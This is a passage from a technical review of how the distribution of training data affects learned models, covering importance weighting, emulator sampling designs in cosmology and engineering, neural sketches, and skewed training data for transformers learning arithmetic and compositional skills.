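| 0.5 | 3 and 0.33 | 36 | 8.6x − 7.1 | 21.7 |
| 1 | 9 and 0.11 | 12 | 8x − 4 | 14.4 |

Half the correction removes 94% of the avoidable error and keeps three times the effective sample size of the full correction. But the last column leaves out noise, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose the true relation is a straight line plus a slight curve, c·x², and the noise has variance 1. Leaving out the weights adds about 126c² to the error in use, however much data there is. Full weighting adds about 0.058 with 100 examples, and this shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With 100 examples, full weighting therefore lowers the error only if c is above about 0.02, but with 10,000 examples the threshold falls to about 0.002. Shimodaira likewise found that the best weights for moderate samples lie between uniform and full weighting.

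Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fitted linear models at a range of weighting powers and averaged them, choosing the averaging weights from the data. They proved that if the linear model is correct, no combination can beat the unweighted fit on average. When the model is wrong, their method's performance approaches that of the best combination as the sample grows. In simulations where the model was wrong, the unweighted fit did particularly well with small, noisy samples, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell.

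They also predicted the birth weight of US babies from 20 facts about the mother, the pregnancy and the child, training on births from 2016 and testing on births from 2024. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they measured how much each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method. With 50 training births, the average gap was 0.0112 kg² for the unweighted fit, 0.0142 kg² for full weighting and 0.0103 kg² for the combination. With 200, the gaps were 0.0009, 0.0010 and 0.0005 kg², in the same order.

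At all four sample sizes tested, full weighting did worse than no weighting. Capping the largest tenth of the weights hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the weights, as people usually do in practice, using 1,000 unlabelled births from 2024, so errors in the weights may explain part of the gap. The result is a good reason not to apply full weights automatically, but the samples were small, so it doesn't show that full weighting would also do worse with many thousands of births.

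Weights can also correct for a shift that doesn't affect the output. Suppose 10% of the parcels in the training data have a printed label, against 90% in use, and the label is unrelated to both the parcel's weight and the output. Including the label in the density ratio would cut the effective sample size from about 12 to 1.5. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses this by learning a compact representation that keeps what is needed to predict the output, then weighting only for the shift that remains in it. If the representation leaves out something relevant, the original bias returns.

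### Flexible models can be misspecified too

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) found, in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, that even a flexible model can do without reweighting only if it can represent the true function. They analysed kernel regression with arbitrary weights. As the data grow, the fitted function approaches the closest function the model can represent, where "closest" depends on the weighted training distribution. If the model can represent the true function, all reasonable weights lead to it. Otherwise, if a best approximation exists, unweighted training approaches the best one for the training distribution, which may not be the best one for the data the model meets in use.

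Their simulations show both cases. The training inputs were centred on 0 and the test inputs on 1.5. With a smooth target and a Gaussian kernel, which favours smooth functions, the unweighted fit was slightly better at the best regularisation setting. Weighting gave the lower error for a second target, which was close to 0 between −1 and 1 and jumped to nearly 1 outside that range. With polynomial kernels, the benefit of weighting was clearest at degree 1, where the model is a straight line.

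The near-step is a borderline case. A Gaussian kernel can approximate such a function as closely as desired on average, so with enough data the unweighted fit should do so too. With limited data and regularisation, the fit is too smooth at the jump, and weighting makes it more accurate where the test inputs lie and less accurate elsewhere. The need for weights in practice therefore depends on the amount of data and regularisation as well as on what the model could represent in principle.

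Gogolashvili and colleagues also proved that clipping, which replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold, can speed up learning when some weights are extremely large. The threshold has to rise with the number of examples so that the bias from clipping disappears.

### Weights that fade in deep networks

A deep network, one with many layers, can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no trade-off between mistakes in different regions for the weights to influence. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256 : 1 to 1 : 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear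 relation between the two.

The loss function explains much of this. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the score of the correct class pulls further ahead of the others. For an example with a large lead m, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying it by 256 gives

256 · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − 5.5)

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the lead by 5.5. Once a network separates the classes, further training can increase all the leads without limit, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear models on separable data, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. It depends on where the examples are, and not on how much each one counts.

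L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the parameters, limits how large the scores grow, and in the experiments it restored part of the effect of the weights. Relying on it is awkward because the strength of the correction depends on a setting that people normally choose for other reasons. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, does not penalise large scores and did not restore the effect. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also kept some effect after 1,000 passes, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

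The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. People usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the data, but under the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. So the weights may still matter in ordinary short training runs. When the test set had a different mix of classes from the training set, weighting improved accuracy early on, but the benefit faded with further training.

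Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated several of these experiments with similar results. On cats and dogs, the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes. The paper also shows the role of misspecification by comparing two models on two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, could not separate the crescents, and its final boundary depended on the weights. A small neural network could separate them, and its final predictions were much the same whatever the weights.

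Both studies mainly weighted classes, so they tested label shift. Vo also tested covariate shift by training a network to tell animals from vehicles, then changing the ratios of cats to dogs and cars to trucks at test time. Accuracy was about 0.503 with weights, without weights and with no shift. That is no better than guessing, so the test can't show whether weights matter under covariate shift. The argument about separation should apply there too, since it doesn't depend on how people choose the weights, but these experiments don't confirm it.

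Removing examples had a lasting effect, unlike weighting the loss. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than their weights for a network that will fit all its training data.

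## Uniform sampling of many parameters in simulators and synthetic data

A simulator lets people choose every training input. An astronomer sets a few physical parameters, such as the density of matter in the universe, and a program calculates what a telescope would observe. Fitting the parameters to real observations can take a million runs of the program, which is slow if each run takes a minute or more. An emulator is a model, usually a neural network, that learns from a limited number of simulator runs to predict the output for other inputs. In *Attention-based Neural Network Emulators for Multi-Probe Data Vectors Part III*, Zhu, Saraivanov and colleagues (2025) emulated CAMB, a program that calculates patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. One run of CAMB took about 100 seconds on nine processor cores, while the emulator took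 a fraction of a second on one core.

The simulator turns the same parameters into the same output in training and in use, so any difference between the training inputs and the inputs in use is a pure covariate shift. The inputs an emulator receives in use depend on how people fit the parameters. Astronomers mostly use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its probability given the observations, called the posterior. The posterior usually fills a tiny part of the ranges people start from, and nobody knows exactly which part until they have done the fit.

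### Latin hypercubes

*Accelerating reionization constraints* (Sarkar and Choudhury, 2025) describes the common ways of spreading runs over the parameter ranges. A grid avoids the gaps and clumps of uniform random sampling but repeats values, so 100 runs on a grid over two parameters try only ten values of each. Latin hypercube sampling avoids this repetition. To place N points, it divides each parameter's range into N equal intervals and uses every interval exactly once. With two parameters and 100 points, each parameter takes 100 different values, and the points are arranged like 100 rooks on a 100-by-100 chessboard where none attacks another.

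This rule guarantees even coverage of each parameter separately, but not of their combinations. A hundred points along the diagonal of the square would satisfy it and leave the rest of the square empty. Designers usually pair the intervals at random, which makes such an arrangement very unlikely. But with many parameters, the resulting points fill the joint space hardly more evenly than random draws do.

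Ramnichal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SE3D*, found no evidence that a Latin hypercube did better than random draws when they trained an emulator on 15,000 examples. The emulator predicts how a galaxy looks at different wavelengths from 16 parameters, such as the mass of its stars and the thickness of its dust disc. They mention the comparison only briefly and tried it at a single sample size, far below the 768,915 examples in their full training set. The result is still plausible, because a Latin hypercube helps most when the output is close to a sum of separate effects, one for each parameter, and the effect of dust on a galaxy's light depends on where the stars are.

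### Most of a high-dimensional box is corners

A grid with ten values per parameter needs 10^d runs for d parameters. At 100 seconds a run, six parameters would take about three years and ten parameters about 32,000 years. Uniform sampling without a grid needs fewer runs, but when there are many parameters, most runs still fall in the corners of the parameter space.

Suppose the plausible parameter values form a round cloud in the middle of the box. The largest ball that fits inside a square or cube takes up much of it, but its share shrinks quickly as parameters are added:

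| Number of parameters | Runs for ten values of each | Share of the box inside the largest ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 79% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.25% |
| 17 | 10^17 | 0.0001% |

With ten parameters, only about 25 of 10,000 uniform runs fall inside the ball inscribed in the parameter cube. The rest have an unusual combination of values, even though each value may be ordinary on its own. A real posterior is often much smaller than the ball, and correlations between the parameters also flatten it.

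If the parcel depot's model in the running example took ten independent inputs instead of one, each with 90% of its values in the lowest tenth of its range, all ten would fall in their lowest tenths for 35% of parcels. Uniform sampling would put only one in ten billion training examples in that region.

Where the points fall is only part of the problem, because a smooth function may need few points and a network can use distant examples. Ramnichal and colleagues found that each parameter they added to the description of a galaxy about doubled, on average, the number of training examples their emulator needed to keep the same accuracy. That growth is still exponential, but going from 10 parameters to 16 multiplies the requirement by 64, compared with a million for the grid.

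### A Gaussian cloud instead of a box

Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing six-parameter training inputs for the same network. For the uniform set, they took a Latin hypercube of 100,000 points over fixed ranges and added uniform random draws. They drew the other set from a Gaussian distribution, cut off at fixed limits. To set its covariance, they forecast the width and correlations of the posterior for an ideal experiment, halved any correlation above 0.4, and multiplied the resulting covariance by 256, which made the distribution 16 times as wide in every direction.

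A prediction counted as bad if its squared difference from CAMB's output, scaled by the measurement uncertainty of an ideal experiment, exceeded 0.2. With Gaussian sampling, the share of bad predictions fell below 10% at about 400,000 runs. With uniform sampling, it was still 31% at 600,000 runs and reached 10% only at 1.2 million. The extra 800,000 runs would take about 200,000 hours of processor-core time.

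However, each emulator was tested on inputs from the same kind of distribution it was trained on. The Gaussian test inputs came from a distribution 11 times as wide as the forecast posterior, and the uniform test inputs came from a slightly smaller box than the training set. The uniform test therefore included corners that the Gaussian test hardly reached, so the uniform emulator scored worse partly because its test was harder.

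In a second test, under more similar conditions, Zhu and colleagues tested both emulators on Gaussian clouds of shrinking size, ending with the forecast posterior itself. The share of bad predictions fell to zero for both. The conditions still weren't identical, because the uniform emulator had learned from 1.2 million runs and its test left out high values of one parameter. Uniform sampling worked in this problem, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that it needs three to five times as much data for roughly the same accuracy.

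They attribute the saving to correlations between the parameters. Changing one parameter can nearly cancel the effect of changing another, so the plausible values lie along a narrow ridge, which a Gaussian cloud can follow but a box can't.

The successful training cloud also differed greatly from the use distribution. Widening a six-dimensional cloud 16-fold lowers the density at its centre by a factor of 16⁶, or about 17 million, before any cut-offs. The emulator still made no bad predictions on parameter values from a fit to Planck satellite data, which lie close to the centre. Training over a much wider region than the emulator would be used on did no visible harm there, as long as the region had roughly the right shape.

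### When the first guess is wrong

Sarkar and Choudhury report a more serious failure of even coverage. Their simulator, SCRIPT, models reionization, the period when light from the first galaxies ionized the hydrogen between them. It has only five parameters, but observations only weakly constrain some of them in advance, so the starting ranges are very broad. They trained an emulator on 10,000 points from a Latin hypercube over the full ranges and used it in an MCMC fit. The resulting posterior was spurious and looked nothing like the one from running the simulator throughout.

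They then chose the training points differently, starting with a complete MCMC fit that used coarse simulations, because SCRIPT runs quickly at coarse resolution and gives similar large-scale results. From that fit they drew 300 parameter settings, ran the detailed simulator on them and trained an emulator. They added 300 more settings at a time until the emulator's predictions on a fixed set of points stopped changing much. This took 1,200 detailed runs at one resolution and 900 at a finer one. The posteriors closely matched those from full fits at the same resolutions, which had needed 80,364 and 114,686 runs.

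The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the two emulators were trained on different forms of χ², a measure of misfit between the simulation and the observations. Over the broad ranges, some simulations fit the observations so badly that χ² was enormous or infinite, so Sarkar and Choudhury discarded the infinite values and trained on the logarithm of the rest. The targeted emulator learned χ² directly. This difference may explain part of the failure, but that difference itself resulted from sampling evenly, since most of the broad range contained simulations that no reasonable fit would use.

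The total saving is also smaller than the saving in detailed runs, because the coarse fit takes time too. Total processor time fell from 374 hours to 82 at the first resolution and from 8,184 to 112 at the finer one. The method helps most when the detailed simulator is slow and a fast version gives nearly the same answer.

### Uniform sampling inside a ball

Nygaard, Holm and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting corners*, proposed hypersphere sampling, which keeps the sampling uniform but removes the corners. It draws points evenly from a ball, or from an ellipsoid stretched along the correlations between parameters, instead of from a box. In their tests, this matched or improved on the precision of a Latin hypercube while using less than a tenth as many points.

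*Emulation of SPHEREx Galaxy Power Spectra I* (Adamo, Gibbins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a problem with 17 parameters. SPHEREx is a space telescope that is mapping hundreds of millions of galaxies, and the emulator predicts how strongly those galaxies should cluster at different scales. Sampling the training parameters from a ball instead of a Latin hypercube reduced the median error, measured as squared difference scaled by the measurement uncertainty, by a factor of about 100.

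Here too, Adamo and colleagues tested each emulator on a held-back tenth of its own data set. The Latin hypercube emulator therefore had to predict outputs in the corners, so the factor of 100 reflects both the ball's denser training set and its easier test. If the ball just fits inside the box, it has about a millionth of the volume, but in 17 dimensions this brings neighbouring points only about 2.2 times closer together.

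In both cases the median error fell as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent of 0.798 for the ball and 0.771 for the Latin hypercube. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.4 times as many examples with either one. If the trend continued, the Latin hypercube emulator would need nearly 400 times as many examples to reduce its error by a factor of 100.

The drawback is poor accuracy outside the ball. Adamo and colleagues accept this because their fits should rarely leave it, and they suggest moving or enlarging the ball and retraining if a fit comes close to the edge. In 17 dimensions, 83% of a ball's volume is in the outer tenth of its radius, so uniform sampling puts most of the training data near the boundary and little near the centre. Runs will concentrate around the best fit only if the sampling density rises towards the centre.

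### Sampling from a tempered likelihood

Janken, Hannestad and colleagues (2025), in *CLiENT*, make the density of training points follow the likelihood, which is the probability of the observations given the parameter values. Unlike Christoffel sampling, which adds points where the model family can spike, this method adds them where the fit is likely to go. The target density is

q(x) ∝ L(x)^(1/T)

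where L is the likelihood and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the training points follow the likelihood itself. As T grows, the density flattens, and in the limit it becomes uniform over the whole range. Janken and colleagues use T = 7, which makes a bell-shaped likelihood about 2.6 times as wide. This is a compromise between matching and even coverage, similar to the intermediate shares people sometimes choose when mixing groups of data.

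The likelihood is unknown at the start, so the method learns it and chooses new training points in a loop:

1. Run the simulator at 5,000 points from a Latin hypercube that extends ten standard deviations either side of a reference value for each parameter. Train a network to predict the likelihood from these runs.
2. Run MCMC on the network's predictions, with the likelihood flattened as above, and draw 5,000 candidate points from the result. This is cheap because it doesn't use the simulator.
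3. Estimate how densely the existing training points surround each candidate, from the distance to its 20th nearest neighbour. Discard the candidate if the density there already reaches the target, using the network's predicted likelihood.
4. Run the simulator at the remaining candidates and repeat the check with the true likelihood. Add the points that pass to the training set.
5. Train the network again and return to step 2, until successive rounds give nearly the same posterior.

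Janken and colleagues tested the loop on data from Planck and several galaxy surveys, with six cosmological parameters and 21 others that describe the instruments and foregrounds. The loop evaluated the true likelihood 22,728 times over ten rounds. After two rounds, its parameter ranges were within 0.1 standard deviations of those from a conventional fit. The whole process took 100 minutes, compared with an estimated 27 hours for a conventional fit on the same hardware. In a harder version with 29 parameters, the error in the 68% ranges was about 0.2 standard deviations, though the conventional fit used for comparison had probably not fully converged either.

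The loop can start from a Latin hypercube even though the first 5,000 points almost certainly include none within three standard deviations of the reference on every parameter. In 27 dimensions, the chance that a uniform point in the starting box falls that close is less than one in 100 trillion. The loop likely works anyway because the logarithm of the likelihood is shaped roughly like a smooth upside-down bowl, so even distant points give the direction of the peak.

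SCRIPT's misfit doesn't have such a convenient shape over its full range, so a rough first emulator is risky. Sarkar and Choudhury warn that it can put the posterior in the wrong place, and later rounds may then add training points around the wrong region. Step 4 of the loop uses the simulator to correct the network where it wrongly predicts that a region is likely. It offers less protection where the network wrongly predicts that a region is unlikely, because the loop may never pick a candidate there. Janken and colleagues didn't compare their final emulator with one trained on 22,728 uniform points, so their results show that the loop works but don't measure its advantage over even coverage.

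### When a search chooses the inputs

Engineers often use an emulator to search for the best design, and the search can reach regions where the training data are sparse. Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour (2026), in *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*, trained a network to predict a well's oil production from its pressure settings at about 20 points in time. Lower pressure brings the oil out faster at first but squeezes the rock, which later slows the flow. One simulation took 5 to 18 minutes, so they could generate only 50 to 150 training examples.

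If an engineer drew each of the 20 pressures independently from a uniform range, nearly every schedule would jump up and down in a way no operator would allow. Valiyev and colleagues first tried simple patterns, such as a straight-line decline with random noise added. They settled on a mixture of smooth declines and schedules that alternate between holding steady and falling, which looked more like the schedules the search visited. With the noisy lines, the error was about 1 to 3% at the search's starting points and above 5% at its end points. With the mixture, it was below 2% at the starting points and below 5% at the end points.

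These are rough ranges from a single application, but as one would expect, the errors were largest near or beyond the edge of the training data. A good score at the starting points therefore did not guarantee accuracy at the schedules the search recommended, and Valiyev and colleagues checked those schedules with the full simulator.

### Synthetic streams for neural sketches

People also generate training data when the real data are too varied or too plentiful to collect in advance. A sketch is a small summary of a data stream that can be used to answer questions about the stream without storing all of it, such as how many packets one address on a computer network has sent to another. Each pair of addresses is called an edge, and the number of packets is its weight. Real streams are highly skewed, with a few very heavy edges and many light ones.

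In a neural sketch, a network learns to write edges into a limited memory and recover their weights. Designers often train it first on synthetic streams, so they must choose a distribution of weights. *Crane* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier sketch, MetaSketch, used synthetic streams that follow Zipf's law. Mayfly, the first neural sketch made for streams of edges, also starts with synthetic data and then adapts to samples of the real stream.

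The choice matters because several edges can share one memory cell, and the network has to estimate how to divide the total. Suppose two edges share a cell that holds 101, and every weight lies between 1 and 100. If all weights are equally common, every split from 1 + 100 to 100 + 1 is equally likely, and the estimate with the lowest average relative error for either edge is 8. If the probability of a weight w is instead proportional to 1/w, lopsided splits are much more common, and the best estimate is 1. With these skewed weights, a network that had learned from uniform training data to output 8 would have an average relative error of 1.52, compared with 0.83 for an estimate of 1.

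Even the best guess is poor, because no training distribution can restore the information lost when edges share a cell. Wang and colleagues point out that Mayfly can't separate heavy edges from light ones, so when they share a cell, it tends to overestimate the light ones and underestimate the heavy ones. Their own sketch, Crane, arranges its memory in layers. When an edge's estimated weight passes a threshold, Crane moves the excess up to the next layer, like carrying a digit in addition. It adds a new layer when the top one fills up. In their experiments, Crane reduced the average relative error in edge weights by a factor of up to 33.8 compared with existing methods.

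Separating edges by size should also make a network less sensitive to the exact shape of its training distribution, because edges that share a cell then have more similar weights. The range of the training weights would still matter. If the synthetic streams contained only light edges, the network would have no examples to teach it to read the upper layers, even if the light edges followed Zipf's law closely.

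## Uniform against skewed training data in arithmetic and reasoning tasks

As with polynomials, evenly spread training data can be a poor choice for neural networks, even when the inputs they are later used on are also evenly spread. In two sets of experiments, from 2023 and 2026, researchers trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind most language models) on problems drawn from different distributions, then tested them all on uniformly sampled problems. Skewed training data usually gave better results.

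### Finding the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, such as 4 for 8 and 12. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to output it for pairs of numbers, called operands, up to a million. Each operand was written as a sequence of digits in some base, so 120 was 1, 2, 0 in base 10 and 4, 0 in base 30. A program generated 300,000 new pairs for each round of training, or epoch, so the model could not succeed by memorising the test pairs.

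Charton used two scores. The first, accuracy, is the share of correct answers on 100,000 uniformly sampled pairs. The second is the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that the model gets right, measured on a test set with about 1,000 pairs for each divisor.

The two scores can differ widely because most random pairs have a small greatest common divisor. Two random numbers are both even a quarter of the time, both multiples of 3 a ninth of the time, and so on for each prime. The chance that they share no prime at all is

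(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)… = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

About 61% of uniformly drawn pairs of integers have a greatest common divisor of 1, so a model that always answers 1 is right for 61% of pairs. For the greatest common divisor to be a larger number k, both integers must be multiples of k, which has probability 1/k², and share no further factor, which has probability 0.61. The share of such pairs is therefore 0.61/k², which is 15% for a divisor of 2 and about one pair in 16,000 for a divisor of 100.

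With uniform operands, the base-10 model was 84.7% accurate but got only 13 of the first 100 divisors right. In base 997, the model got only the divisor 1 right and still scored 61.3%. Bigger networks didn't help. In base 31, models with 300,000 parameters and models with 700 million all stayed at about 61%.

### Three rules that predict every answer

Charton found that three rules describe almost everything these models do:

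1. All pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer.
2. The divisors the model gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other divisor, the answer is the largest correct one that divides it.

In base 10, the 13 divisors the model predicts correctly are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The model outputs 5 when the true divisor is 15, 8 when it is 24, and 1 when it is 7. This happens because the final digit of a number shows whether 2 or 5 divides it, and the final two digits show whether 4 or 25 does, but divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on all the digits.

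Adding up 0.61/k² over the 13 divisors gives 84.3%, close to the measured accuracy. So a model can score fairly well on random pairs by checking only how the numbers end. The best base was 420, which gave 38 correct divisors. Because 420 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digits of a number written in that base can be used to test for more divisors.

Models trained for a long time with large bases sometimes learned a small prime that doesn't divide the base. In one run in base 1000, the training loss was flat for about 100 epochs, then accuracy on the divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs. Even so, models trained with 16 large bases for up to 1,300 epochs predicted at most 30 divisors correctly.

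### More small numbers in training

When operands are sampled uniformly up to a million, 90% of them exceed 100,000, so the training data almost never includes an easy case such as 6 and 9. With log-uniform sampling, one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones, and both operands are below 100 in 11% of pairs. Over 1,000 epochs, this gives about 33 million such pairs, compared with about three under uniform sampling.

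Charton changed the training operands in this way and kept the uniform test set. In base 10, the number of divisors predicted correctly rose from 13 to 48, and accuracy rose from 84.7% to 97.6%. In base 997, the number of correct divisors rose from 1 to 64. The highest number was 73, in base 2401. The first and third rules still held, and the models now learned small primes roughly in order, whether or not they divided the base.

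Log-uniform operands don't make large divisors any more common, so more practice on them can't explain the improvement. Charton proposes that the model memorises easy cases and that these help it with harder ones, much as children learn multiplication tables first, but the experiments don't test this directly. Two kinds of network older than transformers, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, also improved. In base 10, they went from 15 correct divisors to between 30 and 45.

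### Changing how often each divisor is the answer

Charton also changed the distribution of the answers, sampling divisors log-uniformly so that the share of divisor k is proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The divisor 50 then appears about 16 times as often as in random pairs, and the share of the divisor 1 falls from 61% to 19%. With log-uniform operands as well, models correctly predicted up to 91 divisors. A slightly flatter distribution, proportional to 1/√k, raised this to 92 in some bases.

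| Training operands | Training divisors | Correct divisors, base 10 | Accuracy on random pairs, base 10 | Correct divisors, best base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | As in random pairs | 13 | 84.7% | 38 |
| Log-uniform | As in random pairs | 48 | 97.6% | 73 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 65 | 94.3% | 91 |
| Uniform | Uniform | up to 17 | unstable | 99 |

The model in the third row learned more divisors than the one in the second but gets fewer random pairs right, because it was trained on fewer examples of the divisors that most random pairs have. In base 2, the model failed to learn the divisor 1 at all, and its accuracy fell to 16.5%.

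Uniform sampling over divisors made accuracy unstable. In base 10, accuracy was 81% after one epoch, then 6% and 4% after the next two, while the number of divisors the model predicted correctly hardly changed. The model still grouped pairs by their last digits and gave every pair in a group the same answer, but that answer changed from epoch to epoch.

The frequencies within a group explain why. Among random pairs whose greatest common divisor is a multiple of neither 2 nor 5, 1 is the right answer 84% of the time, so a model that can't tell these pairs apart does best to answer 1. When all divisors up to 100 are equally common, the group has 40 possible answers, each right 2.5% of the time. No answer is better than the others, and small changes in the parameters can change which one the model gives, so the three rules no longer predict its output.

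Training on balanced divisors nevertheless produced the models that got the most divisors right. In several large bases, models trained on uniform operands and uniform divisors got 98 or 99 of the 100 divisors right, and log-uniform operands did worse in most of those bases. One of the uniform models, in base 1000, had learned 95 divisors after 740 epochs. It was weakest on the most common ones, with 43% correct for the divisor 1, 74% for 2 and 85% for 3. These errors alone would limit its accuracy on random pairs to about 60%, lower than that of a model that always answers 1. A model trained in the same base on log-uniform operands and divisors reached 97.9%.

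Skewed operands helped in most of Charton's comparisons, but the best distribution of divisors depended on the score. Counting the divisors a model gets right gives all 100 equal weight, as if each came up equally often in use, and training on uniformly distributed divisors gave the highest count. A model meant to give correct answers for random pairs should instead be trained on more examples of the divisors that are common in such pairs.

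Later work on other arithmetic tasks gives mixed support. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) trained models to raise one number to the power of another and give the remainder after division by a third. Log-uniform operands were enough to produce a good model, but balancing the outcomes alone did not give the best performance. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) studied the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Inputs are harder when their binary form ends in more 1s, and each additional 1 halves their frequency, so the natural data are already skewed. Making the number of trailing 1s uniform or log-uniform did not improve the models and sometimes made them worse.

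### Skills that have to be combined

In Charton's experiments, the numbers that became more common were also the easy ones. In *The Power of Power Law*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Wang, Dang and colleagues separated frequency from difficulty by choosing at random which items would be common. Their problems combined several skills, where a skill is one element the model has to learn, such as the effect of adding 3.

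The first task was arithmetic with four operations. Given an expression such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3, the model had to output the result, 2, without writing any intermediate steps. The numbers ran from 1 to 50. In the skewed training set, their frequencies followed a power law with exponent α = 1, so the most common number made up 22% of the draws and the rarest 0.4%. Averaged over four runs, accuracy on uniformly sampled test expressions after 10,000 training steps was about 82% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on the skewed set, and about 64% for the same model trained on uniform data. These results don't show how accurate the uniformly trained model would become with more training.

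The difference was larger in state tracking. A four-layer transformer had to work out the result of four rearrangements of five objects in a row, each drawn from the 120 possible. With uniform training data, it learned nothing useful in 200,000 steps. With α = 1.5 and a random ranking of the rearrangements, it learned the task almost perfectly, even though the rarest rearrangement appeared only 1/27 as often as under uniform sampling.

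Wang and colleagues found the same advantage in two tasks written in ordinary language. One asked questions about invented facts involving 20 or 50 people, in the style of "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?", with each question chaining three or four relations from a set of 20. The other used computer-generated school maths problems with two to eight operations. Models learned both tasks faster when the relations or numbers followed a power law.

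Making easy items the most common helped, but a strong enough skew worked without it. In state tracking with α = 1.5, models learned slightly faster when the rearrangements were ranked from most to least common in numerical order, starting with the one that leaves everything in place. Reversing the order also worked. With the weaker skew of α = 1, numerical order succeeded but a random order did not.

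The skew also had to give individual skills different frequencies. Wang and colleagues sorted the 120 rearrangements into groups and applied the power law across the groups, with equal frequencies within each one. Learning was slower when there were fewer groups.

### The k-fold product task

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues analysed a much simpler task. Each of d skills has a hidden sign, +1 or −1. An example consists of k skills, drawn independently, and its output is the product of their signs. If k is 4 and the signs are +1, −1, −1 and −1, the output is −1. The learner sees the skills in each example and the product of their signs, but never an individual sign.

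The learner in their proof has one adjustable number wᵢ for each skill and predicts the product of the k numbers concerned. Training has to move every wᵢ to the hidden sign wᵢ*. (The proof assumes that k is even, in which case reversing all the signs gives the same products, so that solution counts as correct too.)

Write pᵢ for the probability of drawing skill i, and define

A = Σ pᵢ wᵢ wᵢ*

B = Σ pᵢ wᵢ²

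A measures how well the current numbers agree with the hidden signs, with more weight on common skills. B measures how large the numbers are. Because the k draws are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, and the average loss comes to

L = ½ (Bᵏ − 2Aᵏ + 1)

In one step of gradient descent with step size η, wⱼ changes by

η k pⱼ (Aᵏ⁻¹ wⱼ* − Bᵏ⁻¹ wⱼ)

The first term pulls wⱼ towards its correct sign, and the second shrinks it towards zero. If the numbers start small, the shrinking is negligible at first, and the speed of learning depends on Aᵏ⁻¹.

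### Why uniform data makes a slow start

At the start, the numbers are random, with a typical size r below 1. About half of them have the right sign, so the positive and negative terms in A mostly cancel. With uniform data, all d terms have equal weight, and A is typically about r/√d. With a power law and α above 1, a few head skills have a fixed share of the weight however many skills there are. Their terms cancel less, so A stays at a fixed fraction of r.

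Raising A to the power k − 1 greatly widens this modest difference. With 100 skills, A is typically 0.1r for uniform data and 0.45r for α = 1.5. If each example combines eight skills, A⁷ is 0.0000001r⁷ for uniform data and 0.004r⁷ for α = 1.5. The most common skill in the skewed data also has a much higher pⱼ than any skill in uniform data. Together, these differences make the first pull on that skill more than a million times as strong as on any skill in uniform data.

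A learner estimates these pulls from a finite sample, and sampling noise hides a very weak pull unless the sample is enormous. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to many learners besides the one above. Two random lists of signs agree on about half the skills, and under uniform sampling the correlation between their outputs is only about d^(−k/2). Nearly every wrong list therefore looks equally unrelated to the data, so a learner can't tell how to adjust its guess. A learner that uses gradient descent needs at least about d^(k/2) examples or an enormous number of steps.

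For power-law data with α above 1, they proved that gradient descent on the product model succeeds with about d^(2α) examples. The rarest skill has a probability of about d^(−α), so the number of steps and the number of examples in each step must both grow like d^α. The number of skills per example, k, no longer appears in the exponent.

### Head first, then tail

The formula for one step also shows what happens after the slow start. Wang and colleagues describe three stages.

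In the first stage, the model leaves the flat region around its random starting point. The head skills have the largest pⱼ, so their numbers grow first.

In the second stage, the model learns the remaining skills faster because it already knows the most common ones. With 100 skills and α = 1.5, the ten most common account for 83% of all draws. Once the model has their signs right, A is about 0.83 and A⁷ is about 0.26, at least 60 times its starting value. A⁷ multiplies the training signal for every skill, including the rarest, because an example's output reveals the sign of its eighth skill once the other seven are known.

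In the third stage, the model learns the skills in the tail slowly because they seldom appear in the training data. This drawback is why people want to balance their data.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same stages in state tracking. They divided the 120 rearrangements into five bins by frequency, and found that accuracy improved first in the most common bin and last in the rarest. They also measured the strength of the training signal from examples with one rare rearrangement. Once the model had begun to learn the common rearrangements, the signal was much larger when the other three rearrangements came from the most common bin than when they came from the middle bins. This is good evidence that learning common rearrangements helps a real transformer learn rare ones, even though the formula doesn't strictly apply to it.

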